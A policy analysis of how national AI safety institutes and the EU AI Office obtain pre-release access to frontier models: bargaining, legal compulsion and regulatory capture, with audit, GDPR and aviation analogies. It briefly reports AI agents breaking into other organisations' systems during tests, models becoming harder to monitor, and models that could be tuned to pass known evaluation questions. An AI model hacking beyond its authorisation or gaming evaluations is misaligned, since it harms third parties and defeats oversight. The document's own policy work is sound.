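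De Zoete had written to the chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which made a similar point in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee found that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It also noted that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

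On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that he was opening the institute's expertise to other countries, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next meeting of the G20, the group of large economies that Britain is to chair in 2027. The offer could help governments that have no strong institute of their own. But the institute needs continued access to unreleased American models to inform other governments about them, and the terms of that access may not let it share results.

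### The American center in late 2026

The American center, renamed CAISSI by November, was the British institute's natural partner and had tested several models alongside it. But the September request came from a White House office, and press reports do not describe the center as involved in the request or its withdrawal. The two institutes' good working relations apparently did not protect the British institute when another part of the American government objected.

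The center was in a weak position to protect anyone. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the administration had hired and dismissed one director within days in April, and that his replacement had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was also serving as acting director. The center no longer publishes its reports on models, so an institute that waits for the Americans to go first may not learn when they finish or what they find.

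Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions about the center, so this claim has less support than the vacancy and the end of publication. The center formally remains part of the Commerce Department.

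Outside critics of the change fear that the White House will influence the center's findings, or soften them to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, sees a wider shift in which officials treat model safety as a national security matter for the executive to decide in secret. The September request fits his description.

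The center can't commit its own government. Even if it promised the other members of the Network in good faith to share results on unreleased models, the National Cyber Director could overrule that promise the next day, as could the Commerce Department, which runs the center and issued the June directive. Only the White House could make members a dependable promise, but it doesn't attend their technical meetings and prefers to settle these questions with one country at a time.

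### The interests of a member that hosts developers

Most members of the Network gain when another member gets access, at least if they receive the findings. The American government, however, gains something when its partners have no access.

A government that blocks foreign access gets time to repair its own systems, the advantage its official described. It also becomes the only government that knows what a new model can do, and so the only one whose judgement counts before release. If only one institute had tested o1 in 2024, nobody would have seen that the British and American results on its hacking skills differed. A government that wants its companies to lead the world may find second opinions unwelcome, especially now that its own center doesn't publish. Once British access depends on Washington's consent, Washington can ask for something in return. There is no report that it did so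 in October, but it could at the next launch.

The United States also loses when it restricts allied institutes' access to its developers' models. OpenAI fixed weaknesses that British testers had found in its safeguards, which also protect American users. The two governments could compare Kimi K3 with the best American models partly because both institutes knew how to test such models. Chatham House argues that restricting allied institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared AI emergency. These losses arrive slowly and are hard to attribute to a particular decision, while the head start is immediate.

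Any government with a leading developer in its country would face the same temptation to restrict access. The French government, for example, could ask Mistral, whose model the Network has already tested, to withhold a new model from the British or Japanese institute. But Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and a restriction on those would stop working once the weights were released. The American case is more serious because the models are closed and because so many of the companies whose models the institutes want to test are based in the United States.

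### Whether a joint front would have helped

The Network's other members could in principle have responded jointly to the September request. Press coverage of the request and its reversal mentions no action by the Network, though a private approach could have gone unreported. Britain, the member that lost access, also coordinates the Network and so was best placed to organise a response. It chose to act bilaterally and apparently regained access within weeks.

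The institutes' main leverage over a developer is refusing a deal. Refusal doesn't work against a home government that wants to keep them out, because it gives the government what it asked for. If a group of nine institutes had declined to test GPT-6 Sol until London could test it, they would have excluded themselves without the White House having to ask. The members would need another threat, such as withholding their own findings from the United States or speaking out together against the request.

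A joint objection might have put more political pressure on Washington, which can disappoint one ally more easily than nine. The other eight had a reason to object, because their institutes could be next. But the request named only the British institute, and members that had never had early access to American models would have been using up goodwill in Washington to restore an advantage that only Britain had. Some would have doubted that this was worthwhile, particularly if Britain couldn't share its results with them.

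The administration's attitude is another reason against a joint public protest. In the week of the Politico report, Burnham was calling for a single set of global principles for AI, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Chatham House describes an administration that rejects inclusive multilateral decisions and prefers bilateral partnerships. Some in Washington would have seen a joint protest from the Network as the foreign oversight that McBride described. A minister's quiet request on behalf of an old ally was easier to agree to, and ten institutes could not jointly offer a king's hospitality.

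Whether joint bargaining would have put every member's access at risk depends on the kind of restriction. The June directive applied to all foreign nationals, and Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations. Both restrictions shut out every non-American member, although each had dealt with Anthropic separately. So separate bargaining gave no protection against a rule based on nationality, and joint bargaining would have added no risk.

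A restriction aimed at one member would affect joint and separate agreements differently. If the White House objected only to the British institute, perhaps because of Britain's speech laws, members bound by a joint agreement to accept or refuse access together would have to give up their own access or abandon the British institute. Under separate agreements, the others would keep their access, and one of them might be able to test the model and pass on what it found. Members that value this protection would want a joint agreement to let the rest continue when a government bars one of them, but such a clause would also weaken the deterrent against barring one.

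A front also has to change the developer's mind, since the company decides whether to comply with a request that isn't law. In another invented example, a developer already has the American center's test. A British test would add 2 to its gain, and tests by all nine other members would add only 3, because the tests overlap. If the company expects to lose 5 from Washington's displeasure, it will turn down the British institute alone and all nine together. Washington might find it harder to punish a company for cooperating with nine allies than with one, and if the expected loss fell below 3, the company would accept the front's request. If the expected loss stayed at 5, the members would have to make the company lose more than 2 by refusing them, for example by delaying the model's sale in their own countries.

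## How a legal power to demand access changes the bargaining

The European Union already has the legal power to keep a model off its market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models and fine companies that refuse.

An institute that can only ask for access has little to threaten a developer with, because the company loses only one test and perhaps some goodwill if talks fail. A legal power adds the risk of a fine or a lost market, which lowers the developer's disagreement payoff. In the earlier example of two interchangeable institutes, an agreement with one is worth 8 to a developer and agreements with both are worth 10. If London already has an agreement, one with Brussels adds only 2, and Brussels gets half of that, or 1. If Brussels could compel access after failed talks, it would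 gain 2 from that access, and the developer would lose 3 in staff time, legal fees and delay. Failed talks would then leave the two sides with a total of −1, so an agreement worth 2 would make them 3 better off between them. Brussels would get half of that gain on top of its disagreement payoff of 2, for a total of 3.5, compared with 2.5 from bargaining jointly with London.

This assumes that the developer is sure Brussels would use its power. If both sides put the probability at p, Brussels wins 1 + 2.5p. At p = 0.2 it wins 1.5, and it gains more from the threat than from a joint front only if p is above 0.6. But whatever p is, a fine has the advantage of staying the same however many other institutes have tested the model, so the developer can't answer Brussels by pointing to London's results.

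### What the AI Act allows

The AI Office's powers come in steps, starting with requests for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state each request's purpose and deadline and warn of fines for misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

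According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may then test the model, either because the company's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies or to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can then demand access through an interface or other technical means and appoint independent experts to do the testing.

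*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) requires any decision demanding access to set a time limit and list the technical means of access. The access can include source code, model weights and the servers that run the model, and can extend to everything the company's own employees see. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. No voluntary agreement with an institute is publicly known to go that far.

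The regulation also requires the Commission to check whether an outside expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR, Apollo Research and the other evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. It could also count against the British institute's staff, since the institute has agreements with several developers.

If an evaluation finds serious problems, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

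The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and lists failure to give access as a ground in itself. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for refusing a test, while the limit for any company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, and the company can go to court afterwards. At the pace of Anthropic's Mythos releases, a developer could easily release another model or two before it was fined.

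The AI Office also has limited staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), compared with more than 100 technical staff at the British institute. The office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported.

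### Before or after release

For an institute that wants pre-deployment access, when these powers apply matters more than the size of the fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act's definitions make this doubtful. According to Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the term "general-purpose AI model" excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. The AI Office thus has a clear right to test a model on sale in the EU, but a much weaker claim to one still in development.

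Other provisions suggest that the Commission could be involved earlier. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training. The rule on interim measures also mentions preventing a model from reaching the market, but this requires signs of a breach, so it is not a general right to test first. The EU's courts have not yet settled how far these provisions reach.

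The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers part of the gap. Developers that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to assess the risks of their most capable models before release and to have qualified independent evaluators test them. They can skip the independent testing if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

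ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself. This goes further than the Act's text, which requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and try to make them misbehave, but lets them use their own staff. The commitment to use outside testers comes from the Code, which companies need not sign if they can show compliance in another way. Signatories also choose their own evaluators, so a company can hire a private firm and never contact an institute. The Code probably helps private evaluators more than it helps the institutes in Ottawa or Seoul.

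### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, calls the office's earlier approach "very cooperative". One set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other, about training data summaries, went to more than 30 companies that had not published them as required.

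The Commission did not at first name the companies that had received the safety questions, but by October it had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer, and the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' reporting as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, an official said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

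Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents at all. The definition of a general-purpose model gives a developer at least one argument that it does not, which is that the agents were taking part in tests and a model under test is not yet on the market. This would be hard to maintain for a model the developer was already selling.

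On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the AI Office had incident reports from the companies but no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies had answered the first requests and that formal investigations were possible. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

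By early December there was no public record of the AI Office demanding access to a model under Article 92 or fining a developer. Uuk describes an open letter from campaign groups and researchers who want the AI Office to go through the whole sequence, from evaluations to market removal and fines. Until it has done so once, developers can only guess at p, and they have reason to think it is low, given the 36 staff and a legal dispute over scope.

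### What the EU obtained

The EU's access to Mythos looks like an early success for the law, since it came five weeks after the powers took effect. While Anthropic was still withholding access, a Commission spokesman said that once the powers began, the EU would ensure access "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

The order of events makes the law's role uncertain. Anthropic offered access in late May, more than two months before the AI Office could have compelled it. The American restrictions of June then held up talks that were already slow, and the EU itself wanted a secure framework and agreed terms before it used the model, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. ENISA, the agency that got access, has no powers under Article 92. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of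 Wider Release* (2026) reported that it was to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations. When the access came in September, the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

OpenAI faced the same law but moved much faster, giving the EU access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. By 11 September ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In the spring Anthropic had declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice. The prospect of compulsion may have influenced both companies, but it can't explain the difference between them. OpenAI may have seen an advantage in being more helpful than Anthropic.

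Developers have reason to offer access before the AI Office demands it. A voluntary arrangement lets them help decide the version, the timing and the confidentiality terms. Under Article 92, the AI Office can set all of these by decision, and what it finds can lead to a fine. In the example, the developer ends up with −1.5 if it settles and −3 if it doesn't.

Mythos 5.1 shows the limits of the power most clearly. Bloomberg reported that ENISA would not have access to it. Anthropic supplied it only to American organisations, so it was probably never on the EU market, and the AI Office would have had little legal basis for demanding access. Even if a model is on sale in Europe, a European demand could conflict with an American order. Before offering ENISA access, Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the American government's permission to share Mythos, according to Mint. A fine of 3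 per cent of turnover might not outweigh the penalties for breaking American export controls.

### Passing results to other members

The AI Office can't test a model just because Canada or Japan asks. It may evaluate models to check compliance with the EU AI Act or to investigate risks to the EU, and a request from another country fits neither purpose unless the risk also affects the EU. The Act's confidentiality rules also apply to what the Office learns.

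Article 78, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU if the exchange is necessary and complies with international and trade agreements. The recipients must be "regulatory authorities" of a country whose confidentiality arrangement with the EU or a member state guarantees adequate protection. The Network's mission statement falls well short of such an arrangement because it leaves sharing to each member's judgement.

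The phrase "regulatory authorities" could be a bigger obstacle. The British institute is a research organisation with no enforcement powers, and the American center writes guidelines and voluntary standards. The Commission might read the phrase broadly, but a developer that wanted to keep its secrets from the British institute could challenge that reading. France is the exception among the other members because it belongs to the EU and has a seat on the AI Board. The remaining eight would need their own arrangement.

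Other institutes could still gain something. Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and other sensitive material, but the Commission could publish a general conclusion, such as a finding that a model's safeguards fail against a known type of attack. If the Commission made a developer strengthen those safeguards, the company might well apply the change everywhere instead of maintaining a separate European version. A public decision demanding, say, four weeks with a helpful-only model would also give other institutes a precedent to cite, which they lack now because developers keep voluntary terms secret.

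The Commission might also appoint a foreign institute's staff as independent experts to test a model. The same confidentiality duties would bind them, so they might be unable to tell their own government what they found.

### American auditors' files in China

The clearest recent case of a regulator winning access by threatening to shut companies out of a market concerns company audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, wherever those firms are based. Dozens of countries let its inspectors in, but China refused for more than a decade, citing sovereignty and state secrets, even though more than 200 Chinese companies had listed in the United States.

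The PCAOB first tried negotiation. In 2013 it signed a memorandum with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on sharing documents in enforcement cases, but it still couldn't carry out regular inspections. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted inventing much of its sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which banned trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor three years in a row.

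A year later the PCAOB determined that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which put their clients on course for a ban. On 26 August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect and see the complete files. More than 30 of its staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC's Hong Kong firm. On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access for the first time. Its reports the following May found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined, so the access was deep enough to produce unfavorable findings.

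The PCAOB bargained alone throughout. It had the same expertise and arguments in 2013 as in 2022, and the main difference was the threat to Chinese companies' listings. This suggests that one regulator with a credible sanction can achieve what years of requests did not. The case is weaker evidence on whether joint bargaining helps, because American, European and Japanese regulators never tried asking together without a threat. China's economy was also weak in 2022, which may have made foreign capital more valuable to it.

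The threat was also unusually credible. The statute required the ban once the years had run out, so the Chinese authorities did not have to guess whether an official would be willing to impose it. In the terms of the earlier example, p was close to 1. The AI Act, by contrast, requires the Commission to decide at each step whether to proceed, under pressure from companies and from a US government that resents foreign regulation.

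The two cases differ in several other ways. Audit files from 2021 were still worth reading in 2022, so the PCAOB could wait two years after the law passed, whereas institutes want to see a model in the few weeks before release. The Chinese government was the obstacle to access, and it wanted to protect the threatened companies' ability to raise capital. The EU would be threatening American developers, and the US government might give way, as China's did, or retaliate through trade. China had no comparable way to hurt American markets over the audit dispute.

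The United States also had the power to close off the world's largest capital market. Canada or Kenya could pass the same law as the EU and hardly worry a developer, because their markets are smaller. But countries can make a stronger threat by combining their markets. The EU's threat comes from a joint arrangement in which 27 countries have one regulator for general-purpose models. A developer can't use a private offer to draw Belgium out of this arrangement, as it could with an institute in a voluntary joint front, because Belgium has no separate power to give up.

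### The case against compulsion

Companies can respond to a sanction by leaving. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the Chinese agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would delist from New York. They were among the companies whose audit files Beijing had most reason to protect. A developer could likewise keep its most dangerous model out of the EU and sell a weaker one there. In 2023, Meta kept its social network Threads out of the EU for five months after launching it elsewhere, while it worked out how to comply with European law. Europeans would then avoid some of the risks of using the model, but the AI Office would lose its claim to test the model, and attackers elsewhere could still use it against European networks.

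A company that stays in the market can still delay access. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that the Act let developers easily obstruct regulators by claiming trade secrets with little justification. The July 2026 regulation partly addresses this by requiring access "without undue delay" and within a set time limit, and by allowing the Commission to treat information in formal proceedings as not confidential if a company fails to back up its claim. But a developer could still challenge the access decision in court, and most of a model's commercial life might pass before the judgment.

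The strongest argument for voluntary access is its depth. In 2025 OpenAI helped the British institute study OpenAI's safeguards layer by layer, though no law required it to. The EU regulation formally covers more, including weights and source code, but testers also rely on engineers to volunteer what they know about a system's weak points. An engineer who knows that this information may be used to support a fine has less reason to mention a flaw the evaluators haven't asked about.

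The quality of an institute's testing also matters. When Anthropic was still keeping Mythos from the EU, Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Parliament Magazine in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity", in contrast to the British institute with its "proven track record". He suggested that Anthropic might want only the best testers, with little risk of leaks or bureaucratic delay. On this view, an institute earns access by being useful, and a right to demand access reduces the pressure to become good at testing.

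That argument depends on developers choosing testers for their skill. The British institute had the track record and still did not get access to Mythos 5.1. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) objects that the EU should not have to petition a private laboratory to see a threat to its own infrastructure, and wants the AI Office to build its own capacity to evaluate cyber capabilities. Without that capacity, the office could gain full access to a model and learn less from it than the British institute learns from a few days of voluntary testing.

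The Act tries to keep some of the benefits of voluntary access by letting the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal tests and safeguards before demanding access to the model. If the company is open, the office may not need to go further. But the office can use what it learns to decide whether to evaluate the model, so a careful company will bring its lawyers to the dialogue as well.

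## How shared and separate channels can be captured

Better access helps the public only if the institute that gains it reports honestly on what it finds. Political scientists and economists call an overseer captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees, or of another party with power over it, instead of its public purpose. Capture can happen without bribery. An institute might soften a sentence in a report because its staff want access to the company's next model, without ever thinking of this as a favour to the company.

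If several institutes bargain through one negotiator, anyone who influences that negotiator influences all of them. If each institute bargains separately, a developer can give lenient institutes more access than critical ones and quote whichever institute's test results it prefers.

### Pressure on a shared negotiator

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses the British institute access. A developer could therefore threaten to withdraw access, and the institute could give way, without anyone outside noticing.

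The threat of losing access would weigh more heavily on a negotiator acting for others. If the British institute quarrels with OpenAI on its own account, it risks Britain's access, but if it did so on behalf of all ten members of the Network, it would risk everyone's, and the other nine governments would have reason to urge it to drop the matter. But OpenAI would also lose every government test at once if it withdrew access, so it would be slower to carry out the threat.

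A developer can also try to influence what an institute reports. The British institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If it tested a model for the whole Network and the developer persuaded it to leave out one result as unrepresentative, the other nine members would have no test results of their own to challenge the omission. The developer might be right, but the institute would struggle to check, because companies don't tell its researchers how they train their leading models.

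Most people who can test these models could also work for the companies that build them. The British institute has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and below senior level it pays at most £145,000 a year. Many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars for what some of them call a government "tour of duty". A tester who expects to go into industry afterwards has some reason not to make enemies there, but also a reason to be tough, since companies hire people who are good at finding flaws. One of the institute's teams got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, which is unlikely to have hurt its members' job prospects. Testers at ten separate institutes would have the same conflicting incentives, because the institutes would recruit from the same few companies, but a shared channel would leave every member relying on one group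 of testers who have them.

The pressure could also come from the lead institute's own government. The American center's staff now report informally to the White House, according to the former officials who spoke to the Associated Press, so if the Network let the center negotiate for it, it would be dealing through the White House too. Rost notes that a ministerial decision created the British institute, without legislation, and that its mandate changed twice in 15 months, leaving out bias and discrimination. If the British institute tested models for all ten members, a British minister could also drop a subject for the others, including Canada and Kenya.

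### Rewarding the mild and starving the critical

Under separate agreements, a developer can punish one institute while losing little itself. In the earlier example of two interchangeable institutes, the developer keeps 8 after separate deals. If it drops the institute that criticised it, it still has the other's test and keeps 7, a loss of 1. If the two had bargained jointly, the developer would keep 5 and lose all of it by dropping them.

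A developer can favor a friendly institute over a critical one without threatening anyone, by giving the first four weeks of access and the second four days, and blaming its launch schedule. Keeping the terms secret makes other institutes less likely to be deterred from criticism, but it also makes it hard for the critical institute to prove that the developer singled it out.

Even an open refusal is hard to interpret. Kelly, reporting on the September request, said that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute for the second time in a month, although the White House had asked for the restriction. A developer that wanted to shut out a critic could let people assume that its government was responsible, and a government that wanted to keep foreign testers out could let the company take the blame.

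The developer also chooses which results to quote. Suppose three institutes test a model's safeguards, and two find a way round them while the third doesn't. A launch announcement that cites only the third would be accurate but misleading. Anthropic's statements about Fable 5 resembled this pattern but didn't fully match it. The company mentioned the British institute's progress against the safeguards as well as the American researchers' praise for them, but it chose the words for both. Selective quotation works best when confidentiality terms stop the other institutes from replying.

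### The probability of capture

Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has a 0.2 chance of capture. With one shared channel, the chance that no honest institute is left is 0.2. If three institutes have separate channels that are captured independently, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, which is 25 times lower.

Separate channels help a developer that needs only one friendly report to show at its launch. The chance that at least one of the three institutes is captured is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, more than twice the chance with a shared channel. If all ten members had separate channels, it would be 0.893. Adding institutes with separate channels makes it less likely that all of them stay silent about a danger, but more likely that at least one will vouch for a model regardless of its safety.

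The figure of 0.008 is right only if the institutes are independent, and they are not. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that a shared cause captures all three at once, and that otherwise each institute has an independent 0.1 chance of capture. Each institute's total chance is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, almost the same as before. But the chance that all three are captured is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³, or about 0.101, more than twelve times the earlier figure.

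| | One shared channel | Three independent channels | Three channels with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of capture for each channel | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| All succumb | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.101 |
| Two or more of three succumb | – | 0.104 | 0.125 |
| At least one succumbs | 0.2 | 0.488 | 0.344 |

Adding institutes barely helps against a shared cause of capture. Even with ten institutes, the chance that all are captured is just over 0.1, because it can't fall below the chance of the shared cause. A single channel exposed to the same two dangers would have a 0.19 chance of capture, so splitting it into three only about halves the risk.

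Several institutes are most likely to be captured together because they depend on the same few developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make most of the closed models that the institutes want to see. If these companies all decided to give early access only to institutes that let them edit reports, the institutes in London, Ottawa and Seoul would face the same choice at the same time. An order from Washington would have the same effect. Separate contracts, whatever their terms, would do little to protect the institutes. Institutes that share test questions also share blind spots, and a developer that knew the questions could prepare a model for all of the institutes' tests at once.

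The comparison assumes that a shared channel is as easy to capture as a separate one, which is doubtful. Developers and governments would put more effort into influencing a shared channel because they would gain more from capturing it. But it might also be harder to capture if it had a larger staff and several governments watching it. To match three separate channels that face a shared cause of capture, a shared channel would need a chance of capture of about 0.1, half the figure in the example. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the arithmetic can only help a government identify which of them to worry about.

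### Splitting a regulator

The arithmetic also assumes that separating institutes does not change each one's chance of capture. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue that separation can make collusion harder. They consider regulators who would do a firm favours in return for something. Splitting the tasks and the means of monitoring among several such regulators can leave each with less discretion to abuse, and so serve as a commitment against capture.

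Their result requires each regulator's offer of a secret deal to be a "safe offer", meaning one that the firm will accept whatever its private characteristics. They find that competition between regulators then makes collusion easier to prevent and improves social welfare.

An invented example shows why safe offers matter. A developer's new model may have a biological flaw, a hacking flaw or both. If it has only one, hiding that flaw is worth 3 to the developer. If it has both, hiding them is worth 10, because the model then looks clean. A single institute that tests for both flaws knows which ones the model has, and can ask for up to 10 in return for its silence.

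Now suppose one institute tests for biology and another for hacking. When the biology institute finds a flaw, it doesn't know whether the other institute has found one too. If it wants to be sure of a deal, it can't ask for more than 3, because a developer with only one flaw would refuse. The same is true of the hacking institute, so together they can ask for at most 6. To get honest reports, a government has to make honesty pay better than silence, which now costs 6 instead of 10.

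An institute willing to take risks might ask for 7 and lose the deal whenever the developer has only one flaw. Laffont and Martimort's result doesn't extend to such institutes. As long as offers are safe, the result holds under different assumptions about the firm's preferences and the order of moves.

The Network's members don't divide the work in this way. The British and American institutes covered the same subjects when they tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so each had some idea of what the other would find. This overlap protects against capture differently, since a developer would have to silence both institutes to hide a flaw that both had seen. Dividing the work would come closer to the theory, but the developer would then need to win over only one institute on each subject.

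Laffont and Martimort also assume a government that designs its regulators and can reward them for honesty. Ten institutes answer to ten governments, and no one sets the rewards for all of them. The favours developers offer them would be things like an extra week of testing, which an institute's staff can accept without feeling bribed.

*Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) models two regulators who deal with the same firm, one after the other. Compared with a single regulator, separate regulators leave the firm a smaller informational rent, which is the profit it makes from knowing more than its regulators, but they also reduce economic efficiency. Developers would recognise this inefficiency, since every institute wants to meet the same engineers in the weeks before a launch.

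### Ireland and WhatsApp

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the data-protection authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads the cases against it. Other countries' authorities can challenge the lead authority. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on Facebook because the company's European headquarters are there (Cyprus Mail, 2021). In July 2021 the commission had at least 28 privacy investigations open into Apple, Google and other technology companies, ten of them into Facebook, according to BNN Bloomberg. A company can therefore choose its lead authority by choosing where to put its headquarters, and that country could lose jobs and tax revenue by being strict. This gives critics reason to be suspicious, but it isn't evidence that Ireland has been lenient.

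The WhatsApp case can be examined more closely because the lead authority's first proposal became public along with the final result. In December 2018 the Irish authority began investigating whether WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had properly told people what it did with their data, including non-users whose phone numbers it had obtained from their contacts. Two years later the authority sent a draft decision to its counterparts in other countries. The draft proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021), on which the national authorities sit.

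Eight authorities objected to parts of the draft. The German authority called the fine "hardly noticeable" for the company and argued that Facebook could absorb several like it before its profitability fell by even one percentage point. It feared that other companies would conclude that ignoring the law was cheap. The Polish authority thought Ireland had modelled the fine on one that France imposed on Google in 2019, which Ireland denied. Ireland had found WhatsApp negligent, but Hungary's authority considered the conduct intentional, and Italy's also thought negligence too mild a description.

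The Irish authority rejected these objections to the fine as badly or insufficiently reasoned and referred the dispute to the Board. On 28 July 2021 the Board told it to reassess and increase the fine. The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* set the final fine at €225 million, between 4.5 and 7.5 times what the Irish authority had proposed. WhatsApp had set aside €77.5 million the previous November, well above the top of the proposed range, though that money may also have been for other cases.

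The Irish authority's proposal to fine WhatsApp €50 million does not by itself show capture, since a cautious regulator could easily have proposed the same amount. The authority argued that a fine should be the smallest that achieves the law's purpose, that turnover was only one factor among many, and that calling the conduct intentional might not survive a challenge in the Irish courts. Whether the authority was cautious or captured hardly mattered to WhatsApp's users, because the low fine did not stand.

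The other authorities succeeded because they had received the draft, had a legal right to object to it, and could take the dispute to a body that could overrule Ireland. The Network gives its members none of these. If the British institute negotiated for the other members and accepted a weak publication clause, the Canadian institute could complain, but Britain wouldn't have to change anything.

The European procedure was also slow. The fine came more than two and a half years after the inquiry opened, and WhatsApp then went to court. In February 2026, four and a half years after the fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) allowed the company to challenge the Board's decision directly and sent the case back to a lower court to consider for the first time whether WhatsApp had broken the law. Institutes that have a few days before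 a launch couldn't settle their disagreements this way.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators can also depend on a lead authority because they trust it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the primary certifier of aircraft built in the United States, and other countries' authorities check its work without repeating all of it. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017.

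Under the agreement between the EU and the United States, EASA concentrated on the features it knew to be new, such as the engines and cockpit displays. It missed the significance of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots asking. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), MCAS "was not adequately highlighted" as either novel or critical. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

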